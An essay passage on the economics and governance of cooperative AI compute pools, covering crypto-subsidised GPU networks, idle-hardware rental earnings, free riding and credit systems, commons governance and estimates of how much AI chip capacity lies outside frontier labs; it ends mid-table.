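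Pearl's promoters said its machines ran AI models while they secured the network. But the protocol checks only that a machine has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, and its owner can fill them with random numbers. When Basu wrote a program that did this, a group of miners (people who do such work for crypto tokens) accepted 44 of its results. The most common mining program contained no trace of AI software and used less than 4 GB of a GPU's memory. Basu concludes that the network produced no useful AI computation. His evidence comes from one program and one group of miners, but the inference is strong because miners had a reason not to run real models, which would have slowed their mining by an estimated 10% to 30%. Together AI, a hosting company that had endorsed Pearl, offered a discounted AI service but ran it on its own GPUs.

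Suppliers' incomes were also erratic. Between 22 and 31 May, the price of Pearl's crypto token rose from 30 cents to $1.70, then fell to 61 cents, for reasons unrelated to demand for AI. Basu's estimates of miners' profits are inconsistent. He calculates that a rented RTX 3090 roughly broke even at a token price of 76 cents, but his own eight-hour trial cost $5.70 in rent and earned tokens worth about 95 cents at that price.

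Other networks try to tie rewards to useful work. Bittensor consists of specialised markets called subnets, some of which sell inference. Validators score the suppliers' work, and the scores determine who receives new crypto tokens. Gonka's nodes prove their computing capacity by running calculations that resemble those of a language model, and each node gets influence in proportion to its proven capacity. Both networks still need revenue from customers to pay suppliers without a subsidy.

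### Counting GPUs that don't exist

Rewards for connecting hardware also encourage people to report hardware they do not have. In April 2024 io.net, another crypto-paid network, found that many of the GPUs in its public count did not exist. Attackers had falsified the descriptions that machines send to the network, apparently to collect crypto rewards. The company added regular tests that a machine can pass only if it contains the chip it reports, and the count of connected GPUs fell steeply. It later required suppliers to deposit crypto tokens before they could earn rewards.

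The episode is a reason to treat operators' own figures cautiously. Salad, an established Utah company that rents out gaming PCs, lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*. At roughly 100 to 200 H100e per thousand gaming cards, that would be 6,000 to 12,000 H100e of arithmetic. The count of active GPUs doesn't show how many hours a day they are available or how many have a paying job.

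### What an idle machine earns

Two startups announced similar services in 2026. Far Labs, in Abu Dhabi, splits a model among several machines and promises delays of 100 milliseconds or less. Evolving Edge, in Austin, distributes jobs with Ray, a program that data centres also use. Tom's Hardware reported in September that both were aiming at smaller open models and had not yet shown they could make a profit. Far Labs hopes to draw on an estimated three billion idle GPUs, according to HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*. That estimate counts chips worldwide, and volunteer computing only ever reached a tiny fraction of the machines its organisers could have used.

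Darkbloom, the crypto company Eigen Labs' network of idle Macs, provides better evidence because it published suppliers' earnings and issued no crypto token. Customers pay per token of text, at about half the usual price, and Mac owners receive 95% to 100% of the money. Christopher's *Eigen Labs Is Turning Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network* reports that the network's calculator estimated the journalist's own Mac could earn $280 to $600 a month. But the highest earner on the network's public ranking had made about $6 in the previous thirty days, which left $3.50 after $2.50 for electricity.

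Renting by the hour has paid much better. Basu gives prices and utilisation for the RTX 4090 on Vast.ai before and after Pearl's launch. The table shows a month's income calculated from those figures, assuming the PC draws 500 watts while rented and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out the marketplace's fee and the cost of the machine.

| Machine | Hours rented | Income in 30 days | Electricity | Left for the owner |
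|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkbloom's top earner at its public launch | Paid by the token | $6 | $2.50 | $3.50 |
| RTX 4090 on Vast.ai before Pearl, at $0.34 an hour | 64% | $157 | $35 | $122 |
| RTX 4090 on Vast.ai after Pearl, at $0.51 an hour | 97% | $356 | $52 | $304 |

An RTX 4090 costs far more than the GPUs many people have at home, and the earnings in the last row are unusually high because crypto miners were competing for the cards. Even so, $122 a month, unlike $3.50, is a real incentive to leave a PC on.

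Darkbloom's suppliers later earned more, but only briefly. Earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day, presumably for one machine, by the end of October, when Tom's Hardware published *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference*. Darkbloom lists a price of 16.5 cents per million output tokens for Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model. If we ignore the smaller charge for input, a Mac would have to generate about 86 tokens a second nonstop to earn $1.23 a day.

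Eigen Labs told suppliers to expect prices to keep falling. The price of Anthropic's tokens had dropped by 77% in under five months, from $2.65 to 62 cents per million. Kydo, a researcher at Eigen Labs, attributed the general decline to cheaper data centres, where output per Nvidia cluster had risen about twentyfold during the year. He estimated that data centres could cut prices by 90% and still make a profit, according to Tom's Hardware. People who sell computing time on idle Macs have to compete with the prices that new Nvidia chips make possible, without any gain in their own machines' output.

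### How dispersed the hardware is

The next table compares the four systems that have the most useful evidence. Salad's network size is the company's own figure, and the sizes for Vast.ai and Pearl are Basu's estimates.

| System | Hardware | Who pays the owners | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | About 2,000 machines with cheaper GPUs, plus more powerful ones | Customers, by the hour | Each customer, through the company's marketplace |
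| Salad | More than 60,000 consumer GPUs a day | Customers | The company |
| Darkbloom | Macs with Apple's own chips | Customers, by the token | Eigen Labs' server |
| Pearl | Equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090s | The network, in new crypto tokens | Groups of miners, who assign no AI work |

There may be fewer independent owners than the number of machines or sellers suggests. Some sellers resell chips that belong to someone else. Prime Intellect's marketplace, for example, offers capacity from many cloud companies, so the same chip may be available both there and from the company that operates it. Vast.ai lists data centres alongside hobbyists, and most of the GPUs in the SYNTHETIC-2 run were in data-centre machines.

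Even a network of gaming cards can have large owners. Basu examined the fifteen biggest accounts in AlphaPool, a group that supplied about 21% of Pearl's computing power. The machines' speeds suggest that more than 90% were gaming cards or similar hardware. The fifteen accounts had 8,012 machines online, an average of 534 each, which for a single owner amounts to a small data centre. Some accounts may combine several people's machines, and because Basu chose the largest accounts, the rest of the network could be more dispersed.

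One company can also control GPUs spread across many locations. *EV charging company plans to deploy 100,000 Nvidia GPUs in pods* (Tyson, 2026) describes an American car-charging company's plan to install the GPUs in roadside pods, with up to 48 in each. That would take at least 2,083 pods. At roughly $2 million for a full pod, the hardware would cost more than $4 billion, and a single company would operate it. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* describes a plan by the company Span to attach units with 16 Nvidia GPUs to homes. Jonathan Koomey, who studies data centres' energy use, points out that such schemes have to outweigh the economies of scale of ordinary data centres. These schemes could ease a local shortage of electricity without giving more people control over the chips.

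Control over the software and the flow of requests is often more concentrated than the hardware. Every Darkbloom request goes through Eigen Labs' server, which determines which Macs are eligible and stops sending work to any that fail its checks. The software on the Macs updates automatically. Far Labs' system likewise chooses the machines for each request.

Influence can also be concentrated in networks that let participants vote. In Bittensor, validators with more crypto tokens behind them have more influence over rewards, so a few large holders could direct much of the money even if thousands of people supplied the chips. Gonka doesn't give votes to people who merely buy its token, but it bases influence on computing capacity, which favours whoever owns the most hardware.

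An intermediary outside the network can matter just as much. Tom's Hardware reported that the routing service OpenRouter began to favour speed over cost in 2026 and that Darkbloom's earnings were falling. After such a change, cheap but slow machines can lose customers even if their owners do nothing differently.

### When everyone wants chips

In 2026 hardware became much more expensive to rent. The table gives hourly prices per GPU.

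| GPU and type of rental | Earlier price | Later price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 | 38% |
| B200, spot market | $2.31 in early March 2026 | $4.95 about six weeks later | 114% |
| RTX 3090, Vast.ai | $0.145 in mid-May 2026 | $0.276 two weeks later | 90% |
| B200, spot market | $6.38 in early September 2026 | $8.92 in early December 2026 | 40% |

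The H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the spring B200 prices come from Tunguz (2026), *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*. The last row is from InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. Both B200 rows use data from the price tracker Ornn, which shows rents nearly quadrupling in nine months. A separate SemiAnalysis index shows a smaller rise in the autumn, from $5.52 to $6.62.

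Basu attributes much of the increase for cheaper cards to Pearl. The price of an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months before the main mining program was publicly released on 15 May. Across cheaper cards on Vast.ai, prices rose by 38% and the share of machines in use rose from 57% to 94%. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which attracted fewer miners, rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributes that 15% to general AI demand and the other 23 percentage points of the increase for cheaper cards to Pearl. This assumes that both groups of prices would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, but the timing supports the estimate. The subsidy supposedly paid for AI computing, but it made computing more expensive for researchers who rent cheap cards.

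Availability was an obstacle as well as price. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU by early 2026, and customers who had machines would not give them up even as prices rose. A pool that rents by the hour could lose its hardware just when it needed more. A long contract would prevent this, but somebody would have to commit to a year's rent before knowing how many people would use the pool.

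A frontier lab can also afford to pay more. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to more than 70% in early 2026. At a 70% margin, each dollar of revenue costs 30 cents to serve, so the company's inference costs could more than triple before they exceeded its revenue. A nonprofit pool that sells tokens at cost would have to raise its prices or find a donor to cover any increase.

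New chips widen this difference. Nishball and colleagues report that the best GB300 setup produces 17 to 32 times as many tokens per GPU as the best H100 setup, while each GPU costs about 70% more to own and run. Each token therefore costs between a tenth and a nineteenth as much. That helps explain how rents could rise while token prices fell, as Phillips (2026) noted at the end of November in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. A pool that rents older chips and sells tokens then faces rising costs and falling income.

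### Can higher prices draw out idle hardware?

Advocates of these networks reply that dispersed hardware becomes useful during a shortage. FAR Labs' *Distributed compute for real-time inference* argues that new data centres take time to build, so a few owners control prices and access while gaming cards sit unused in millions of PCs. Higher rental prices should persuade some PC owners to connect their machines, which they could do within minutes.

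Pearl supports part of this argument. Basu estimates that mining took up about 740 cheaper machines on Vast.ai, a tiny fraction of a network equivalent to 320,000 cards. Most of the network's hardware must therefore have come from elsewhere, and it joined within about three months of launch. An RTX 3090 has 24 GB of memory, enough for a four-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B, so many of these cards could have done useful work with a small model.

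But nothing kept them working on AI, and the price mechanism that advocates rely on took hardware away from AI users. Basu describes a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl, reported earning $220 a day and advised viewers of his video to do the same. That is $44 a day per card, compared with about $29 at Vast.ai's median asking price.

Higher rents also bring in less new hardware than they otherwise would, because parts have become more expensive. Nishball and colleagues estimate that memory prices rose sixfold in a year. Higher rents can quickly attract existing gaming cards, but those cards don't have enough memory for Kimi K2.6.

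Late in 2026 there were signs that the shortage might ease. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic handed back some rented chips and SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30%. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some startups appear to have rented more than they could use. But the price indexes had dipped only slightly and briefly after the new American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies. InternetUA reports that the head of one cloud company told TechCrunch that about a gigawatt of capacity might return to the market, too little to cause a serious glut.

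Lower rental prices would help a pool that rents its machines, but they would also give owners less reason to connect idle ones. A pool whose members already own their hardware doesn't have to bid for it, but in a shortage those members give up more rental income by staying. In the Vast.ai example, the owner of an RTX 4090 who lent it to a pool for free would have given up about $122 a month before the surge and $304 after it.

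## How can a compute cooperative prevent free riding and settle who goes first?

Members of a cooperative give up rent when they lend their machines, so each would be better off if only the others lent theirs. Using a shared resource without contributing a fair share to it is called free riding. Suppose a pool has 1,000 members, and every unit of computing that someone contributes creates three units of benefit, shared equally. The contributor gives up one unit and gets back 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.003, so a member who withholds a unit is 0.997 better off, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 contribute a unit, everyone receives three, a net gain of two. If only 600 do, everyone receives 1.8, so the contributors gain 0.8 each and the other 400 gain 1.8 each.

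That arithmetic applies to a pure public good such as street lighting, which a town can't switch off for one resident. But a compute pool's coordinator can refuse requests, so the pool can make access depend on contribution.

A cooperative can't save unused computing time for later. If the owner of a graphics card couldn't have rented it out, serving a free rider for an hour costs only the electricity, about 7.5 cents for a PC that draws 500 watts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. When every machine is busy, serving the same free rider makes a member wait, which is a much greater loss to the pool. A cooperative can therefore be generous in quiet hours and needs strict rules mainly for busy ones.

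### What happened in file sharing

Gnutella, a file-sharing network without a central server, relied on users to share files voluntarily. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled its traffic for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses. So the network depended on far fewer people than its size suggested. A follow-up, *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005), found that performance was getting worse.

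The mathematical models in *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* suggest that peer-to-peer networks can work well even with heavy free riding. But file sharing has an advantage over shared computing, because every download creates another copy that someone else could fetch, while an answered prompt usually leaves nothing for the next user.

BitTorrent, a later system, made users trade pieces of a file. Each user's program sends pieces mainly to those who have recently sent it data fastest. Newcomers have nothing to trade, so the program also serves a few users unconditionally, as the University of Washington's *Bittyrant* explains. Cheaters can exploit this. *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* introduced BitThief, a program that downloaded entire files without uploading any real data. The trading rule still encourages ordinary users to share. In controlled experiments with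 more than 40 computers, *Clustering and Sharing Incentives in BitTorrent Systems* found that the incentives worked, though less well when the original source of the file was slow.

Direct trading works poorly in a compute pool because two owners of graphics cards rarely need each other's card at the same moment. It suits file sharing better, since two people downloading the same film want pieces from each other at the same time. A compute pool needs a record of what each member has contributed, so that members can lend their cards now and use other members' cards later.

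Private BitTorrent communities tracked how much each member uploaded and downloaded, and required members to keep their upload-to-download ratio above a threshold, often 0.7. *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2014) cites measurements showing that these communities had at least nine times as many uploaders per downloader as public ones, and downloads three to five times as fast.

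The rule got members to contribute, but it also led them to offer far more than others wanted. In CHDBits, one of these communities, the median member had spent 70 days downloading and 1,100 days offering files, counting each file separately. About 80% of the files on offer had nobody downloading them, so many members were still waiting for a chance to earn credit. The equivalent in a compute pool would be thousands of graphics cards left on all night with no work to do, to protect their owners' ratios.

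Flat pricing was another weakness. Zohar and Kash (2012), in *Economics of BitTorrent Communities*, followed DIME, a community for sharing concert recordings, for half a year. Downloads of new and old files cost the same per megabyte, but members could earn much more by passing on new ones. When the site temporarily made downloads free, members shifted towards the old files they had avoided because sharing them earned so little. A compute pool that charges the same per token at all hours would likewise give members no reason to move their work to quieter times.

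### Kudos and co/core credits

AI Horde is a volunteer pool that generates images and text for anyone, free of charge. Each job is worth a number of points, called kudos, which go to the volunteer whose machine completes it. *The Kudos-based economy for the KoboldAI Horde*, which the founder wrote under the name dbzer0, describes the original design, in which the same amount is deducted from the user's balance, even if that takes it below zero. Users with the most kudos go first when the pool is busy, but when machines are idle, even a user deep in debt gets an answer at once. Free riders therefore get capacity that would otherwise go unused.

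According to AI Horde's *Kudos*, some unusually demanding jobs now require a sufficient kudos balance. Volunteers also earn a small amount of kudos for every ten minutes their machine is available. Most of the requests AI Horde fulfils come from anonymous users, and most volunteers' kudos go unspent. The system is closer to organised giving than to trade, and it works because enough volunteers are happy to give.

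The company Graze launched co/core in June 2026, after a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 model worldwide. Graze describes it as a cooperative in which people run open models for one another on hardware they already own. A newcomer receives a million credits, and one credit covers roughly one token. When a member spends credits, 95% go to the owner of the machine that did the work and 5% to a common account, which distributes them to all active users each month. The idea comes from mutual-credit systems such as Switzerland's WIR, a cooperative bank founded in 1934, and from the dividends of consumer cooperatives.

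Suppose a translator joins the cooperative with her desktop computer. In a quiet week she needs little computing power, so other members use her machine. The next week she gets a large contract and keeps the machine mostly for herself.

| | Tokens served to others | Credits earned | Credits spent | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On joining | | | | 1,000,000 |
| Quiet week | 2,000,000 | 1,900,000 | 400,000 | 2,500,000 |
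| Busy week | 200,000 | 190,000 | 2,600,000 | 90,000 |

The scheme worked for the translator, since she gave when she had time to spare and collected when she needed help. The pool could help her because other members had a quieter week. If all 1,000 members want 2.6 million tokens in the same week, and the machines can produce only 2 million per member, requests for 600 million tokens have to wait, however many credits people hold. In a week when nobody needs much, her machine would get few requests and she would earn almost no credits.

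There is little evidence yet about how co/core works in practice. Belshaw and Watson (*FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, 2026) planned to test it with a group but switched to SwarmLLM because they wanted something smaller that people could experience together. SwarmLLM splits one model across the computers of people in a shared session. They still think exchanging work is worth testing.

### Too little credit and too much

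A cooperative that runs on credit can stall even when everyone is willing to work. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, retell the story of the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, whose members paid each other in coupons worth half an hour. At one point many couples were staying home to save coupons and looking for babysitting work, but nobody could earn a coupon unless another couple went out. Issuing more coupons solved the problem, but eventually most couples had so many that they no longer wanted to babysit, and those who wanted to go out couldn't find a sitter.

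In Kash and colleagues' mathematical model, members offer to work only while their balance is below a personal limit. Adding credit helps at first because more members can pay. Beyond a critical amount, nobody offers to work because every member's balance has reached their limit. Jia, Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 1,000 file sharers in *Systemic risk and user-level performance in private P2P communities* (2013). They gave some sharers enough credit for one download and the rest none. The middle column compares the data exchanged with the highest amount in any of their experiments.

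| Members who started with credit | Data exchanged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | Stops, because nobody can pay |
| 30% | 22% | Keeps going |
| 50% | 78% | Keeps going |
| 70% | 97% | Keeps going |
| 80% | 59% | Keeps going in some runs, stops in others |
| 90% | 0.1% | Stops, because nobody wants to earn |

The best share, 70%, is close to the level that causes collapse. Lowering it to 50% reduces output by about a fifth, but raising it to 90% eliminates nearly all output. A cooperative that doesn't know its members' habits well should therefore issue somewhat less credit than seems ideal.

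Generous members and hoarders complicate the choice. Kash and colleagues show that having members who work without wanting payment has the same effect on the others as adding credit, while having members who collect credit for its own sake has the same effect as removing it. AI Horde's unspent kudos could belong to either group. The difference would show in an emergency, because kudos never expire. If the volunteers with large balances all spent them in the same week, they would fill the front of the queue for days.

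AI Horde also creates kudos freely. Volunteers earn them for serving anonymous users, whose shared account in the original design just goes further below zero, and for hours their machines spend waiting for requests. Because kudos mainly rank users, the extra supply harms newcomers. A registered user starts with at least 25 kudos and ranks behind everyone who has been collecting them for years. If kudos could be exchanged for a fixed amount of computing, the extra supply would cause inflation instead.

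A starting grant like co/core's million credits helps newcomers but also lets them free ride. Someone who joins, spends the grant and leaves has contributed nothing, yet the credits remain in circulation as claims on the members who stay. The grants also reward Sybil attacks, in which one person opens multiple accounts. Kash and colleagues calculate that the first few false identities bring most of the benefit, so even a moderate cost per account should keep their number small.

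When a pool genuinely grows, *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks* (2007) recommends keeping the average credit per member constant. A pool that grows from 1,000 to 1,500 members would therefore increase its total credit by half. Small loans would also help, because a member who runs out of credit could keep working and repay later. The loans need a limit, or members could use them to free ride.

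### How public facilities divide their computers

University clusters usually avoid hoarding by letting old claims fade. Slurm, a scheduling program that many of them use, offers a rule called fair share. In its classic form, a group's priority depends on

2<sup>−*U*/*S*</sup>,

where *U* is the group's share of recent use and *S* the share it is entitled to. A laboratory entitled to 10% of the cluster scores 0.5 if it has used exactly that much, 0.25 if it has used 20%, and 1 if it has used nothing. Earlier use counts for less as time passes. After a long absence a group goes to the front of the queue, but it can't build up a claim to the whole machine.

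A cooperative could set *S* according to the hardware each member has recently supplied. This would protect the cooperative from members spending many old credits at once, but it would be less attractive to the translator, who might lend her machine for a year to prepare for one very busy month. Credits that lose perhaps half their value every six months would be a reasonable compromise for her.

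National facilities usually allocate time by the merit of the project. ACCESS, which the US National Science Foundation started in 2022 to allocate time on research computers, set limits of 400,000 credits for a project with a short description, 1.5 million for a one-page proposal and 3 million for a longer one that reviewers assess. Researchers who need more compete before a panel. People who own no hardware can get time under these rules, which they couldn't under a rule based on contribution. But the rules work only because taxpayers have bought the machines, and they give private owners no reason to add theirs.

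Researchers who shared AI models through Switzerland's OpenTela averaged at most 680,000 tokens each a month, so co/core's starting grant would last such a user about six weeks. A programmer who runs agents all day could use it up much sooner.

Tan, Vincent and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that governments and other public institutions should pay for this kind of service, because few organisations can afford to run and oversee open models. The Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that opened in 2025, offers the Swiss model Apertus on hardware that its partners provide. Collecting contributions through taxes largely removes the free-rider problem, but users still have to queue, and whoever controls the budget has a strong say in who goes first.

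### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals that their users had managed for generations without dividing them up or giving control to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles shared by the arrangements that lasted. They include clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions and a say for users in changing those rules. A compute pool can directly adopt several of these principles as rules.

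A cooperative first has to decide who belongs to it. AI Horde serves everybody, which is admirable but leaves outside demand unlimited during busy hours. A cooperative could serve the public when it has spare capacity and reserve busy hours for members with verified identities.

Monitoring is easier in a compute cooperative than in a fishery, where people have to watch each other's boats. The coordinator already counts every token, and random audits can show whether a node ran the promised model. Members still need access to the token totals, since an operator who keeps the only records could favour friends.

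Ostrom found that lasting communities punish a first offence lightly and repeated ones more severely. Private BitTorrent communities similarly warn a member with a poor upload-to-download ratio, then block their downloads and finally expel them. AI Horde's trust system also flags volunteers whose machines produce bad results before it excludes them. A compute cooperative has a further reason for patience, because many bad answers come from wrong settings. It could begin with a warning and a week to fix the fault, then take away priority in busy hours, and expel only those who keep cheating.

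Farmers in Valencia settle irrigation disputes quickly and at little expense. They elect an official for each canal, and these officials meet every Thursday outside the cathedral to judge complaints. A compute pool needs a similarly quick process. For example, three members from different institutions could inspect the logs and rule within a few days. AI Horde relies much more on its founder, dbzer0, who threatens in *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?* to abolish kudos transfers altogether if people start selling kudos for money.

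Valencia's farmers are neighbours who expect to deal with each other for decades. Strangers in a worldwide pool lack those ties, and expulsion means little to them if they can return under another name. This is a reason to follow Ostrom's principle of building large systems from smaller ones. Each university or local group would control its own members, and a federation would handle only matters between groups. LSE's *The Grassroots Project* proposes a similar structure for digital cooperatives, with rules that members vote on and elected managers who have "real authority".

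### Who declares an emergency?

Valencia's farmers also agreed in advance how water rights would change with the weather. The canals have different rules for abundance, seasonal shortage and severe drought, and the elected officials decide together when a shortage has begun. In a severe drought, the crops in greatest need get water first.

A recent precedent in computing is the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which the US government, IBM and others formed in March 2020. About 40 companies, universities and public laboratories offered computing time. Experts reviewed proposals and matched the accepted ones to suitable machines, and about a hundred projects received time. Hardly anyone disputed that there was an emergency or that research on the virus should come first.

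A cooperative meant as a counterweight to concentrated power can't rely on its members to agree on what counts as an emergency. If a government cuts off a commercial model, some members may see an abuse of power and others a sensible security measure. The cooperative should therefore define emergencies by facts that everyone can check, such as a quarter of the members losing access to their usual provider for 24 hours. An elected committee could then declare an emergency for three days, and only a vote of the members could extend it.

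They also have to settle whose work comes first. Suppose the 1,000 members request 6 billion tokens in a week and the pool can produce 2 billion. Allocation by credits would favour whoever had saved the most. Equal shares would give everyone 2 million, which might be too little for a hospital and more than a hobbyist needs. The members could instead agree beforehand on a mixture:

| Purpose | Tokens per week |
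|---|---|
| A guaranteed minimum of 500,000 for each member | 500 million |
| Essential services on a list that members approve every year | 1,000 million |
| Everything else, by fair share | 500 million |

The list would cause arguments, but it is better to have them before a crisis. The numbers also hold only if owners leave their machines in the pool. AI Horde lets volunteers put their friends and relatives first, even those deep in debt, and stop whenever they like. Many owners would probably do both in a crisis. A cooperative planning for one has to ask members to pledge part of their hardware in writing and accept that this will put some people off.

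### Refusing uses and limiting large contributors

AI Horde filters out sexual images of children and forbids the sale of kudos. It accepts any other use, including paid services built on it, because its founder thinks stricter control would destroy its openness or require more moderation than the project could survive.

A pool with stronger models would face harder cases, such as a member who uses it to attack computer networks. Finding such requests would require inspecting prompts, which conflicts with the privacy that many members join for. A cooperative of known institutions could instead make each institution responsible for its own users, investigate complaints, and suspend any institution that fails to act. This would miss some abuse that inspecting prompts would catch.

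A different danger is that a large contributor could dominate decisions. The P2P Foundation's *Towards Cooperative Ledger Governance Models* explains that cooperatives traditionally give each member one vote and distribute dividends in proportion to participation. If one of fifty universities supplied 40% of the chips, it would receive a large share of the benefits but only 2% of the votes. In networks that give votes in proportion to computing power, it would come close to a majority on its own.

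Even with equal votes, a large member has power because it can leave. If that university threatens to withdraw its chips, the other 49 members have to take the threat seriously. They could limit how much they depend on it. Suppose they supply 60 chips for every 40 of the university's. To keep the university's share of the chips used for essential work at or below 20%, the pool could rely on only 15 of those 40, since 15 ÷ 75 = 20%. Essential work would then have 75 chips instead of 100, and the other 25 could run jobs that tolerate interruption. A long notice period would give some further protection.

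### How much central authority?

Somebody has to apply all these rules, and a single authority can do so fastest. It can move every machine to an urgent task, stop an attack and correct a bad price without waiting for a vote. AI Horde's founder, for example, introduced a one-kudos charge that discourages users from splitting a request into many, and countermeasures against a raid on its text service. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw quotes and summarises a broader argument by the writer Alex Chalmers, that decentralisation works only within a framework that can coordinate local groups, set boundaries and intervene when something goes wrong.

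But a coordinator who can decide the order of jobs could also use that power to keep a member's jobs at the back of the queue. People who join a pool because they fear that one company or government could cut them off would still face a smaller version of that risk. Chalmers also recognises this danger, and argues that freedom has depended on power being "answerable to more than one authority at a time". But he doubts that community-run systems will ever match the leading labs.

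A compute cooperative needs a manager who can act alone on scheduling, security fixes and the first days of an emergency. Changes to membership, the list of essential services and the voting rules can wait until the members decide, and a manager who could make them alone could stay in charge indefinitely. Elections help prevent this, as does a realistic chance for members to leave.

Anyone can copy AI Horde's software for free, so unhappy users can start their own Horde. But they would have to build it almost from nothing, because separate Hordes share no workers, users or kudos. The designers of co/core tried to solve this by storing records of completed work outside the company's database, where a competing exchange could read them. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* (2026) points out that such an exchange could also settle accounts in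 its own way. However, co/core had only one exchange at launch, so its members had nowhere else to take their records.

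## How much output could a pool produce beside a frontier lab?

A cooperative's members can share only the output of machines they control, however well the cooperative manages its queue. The largest possible pool therefore depends on who owns the world's AI chips and who is already using them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of AI chips by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install them, so about 16 million H100e were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

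The companies that own the chips often aren't the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, while Google assigns about half of its AI compute to its cloud business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table is calculated from the 16 million H100e.

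| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the running chips. If only 12 million were running, their share was just over half. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips.

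These figures are encouraging for a pool, because the 29% of chips that the five largest owners don't hold comes to 5.8 million H100e, more than three times what OpenAI was using. The total stock has grown a lot since then, and would reach about 52 million H100e by the end of 2026 if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Li found. The estimates for individual labs stop at December 2025, so the comparisons below use that date.

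### Who owns the remaining 29%

SpaceXAI's two data centres in Memphis account for about 550,000 of the 5.8 million H100e. China probably accounts for about 2 million, since Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there. An alliance between China and the West would be very hard to form, so the estimates below exclude China's chips.

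That leaves about 3.2 million H100e with smaller cloud companies, other businesses, universities and governments. The largest companies already rent much of this hardware. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI and Meta, for example, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller clouds to supply its own customers. Other owners need their chips for recommendation systems, image generators or biology.

Suppose half of the 3.2 million H100e is free of such commitments and a tenth of that half joins a pool. The pool would then have 160,000 H100e, more than half the size of the largest data centres that Epoch AI counted in late 2025. Nobody has measured either share. The tenth is based on participation in volunteer computing, where 5% to 10% of people who hear about a project take part, and institutions may behave quite differently.

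### How much do home graphics cards add?

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates the combined computing power of the world's graphics chips and Google's own AI chips at 3.98 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, with a range from 1.4 to 7.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Google's chips account for less than 1% of the total. The estimate for graphics chips multiplies each year's sales by the computing power a dollar bought that year, then subtracts the chips that had probably worn out, assuming an average life of six years. It includes data-centre chips and probably the simple graphics circuits built into ordinary computers, and it assumes that every chip runs at its maximum speed.

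This estimate is difficult to convert to H100e because it is mainly for 32-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100e by 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about thirty times as fast. Dividing the estimate by the H100's 32-bit speed gives 59 million H100e, three times all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, while dividing it by the 8-bit speed gives 2 million, a tenth of all those chips.

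Folding@home's peak in 2020 has the same problem. The next table converts both the published figure and the strictest count into H100e.

| Folding@home's peak | Divided by the H100's 32-bit speed | Divided by its 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.43 exaFLOPS, as published | 36,000 H100e | 1,200 H100e |
| 0.5 exaFLOPS, strictest count | 7,500 H100e | 250 H100e |

The middle column shows how many H100s could have done Folding@home's own work. Neither column shows how well the volunteers' machines would have run a language model, which depends on their memory and their speed at low precision. Counting graphics chips is more useful, and the strictest count found about 280,000. If each were an RTX 3090, which is rated at 284 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 0.14 H100e, they would add up to about 40,000 H100e.

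Most home hardware has too little memory. Qwen3.8 27B takes up 14 GB at four bits, so a card that serves several users needs about 24 GB. This estimate assumes that there are 200 million gaming PCs worldwide, with 8 GB cards on average, and that 4% of them have 24 GB or more. These figures are guesses, and the 4% could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Home hardware | Cards | Total memory, in H100s | Arithmetic | Largest model a card can serve |
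|---|---|---|---|---|
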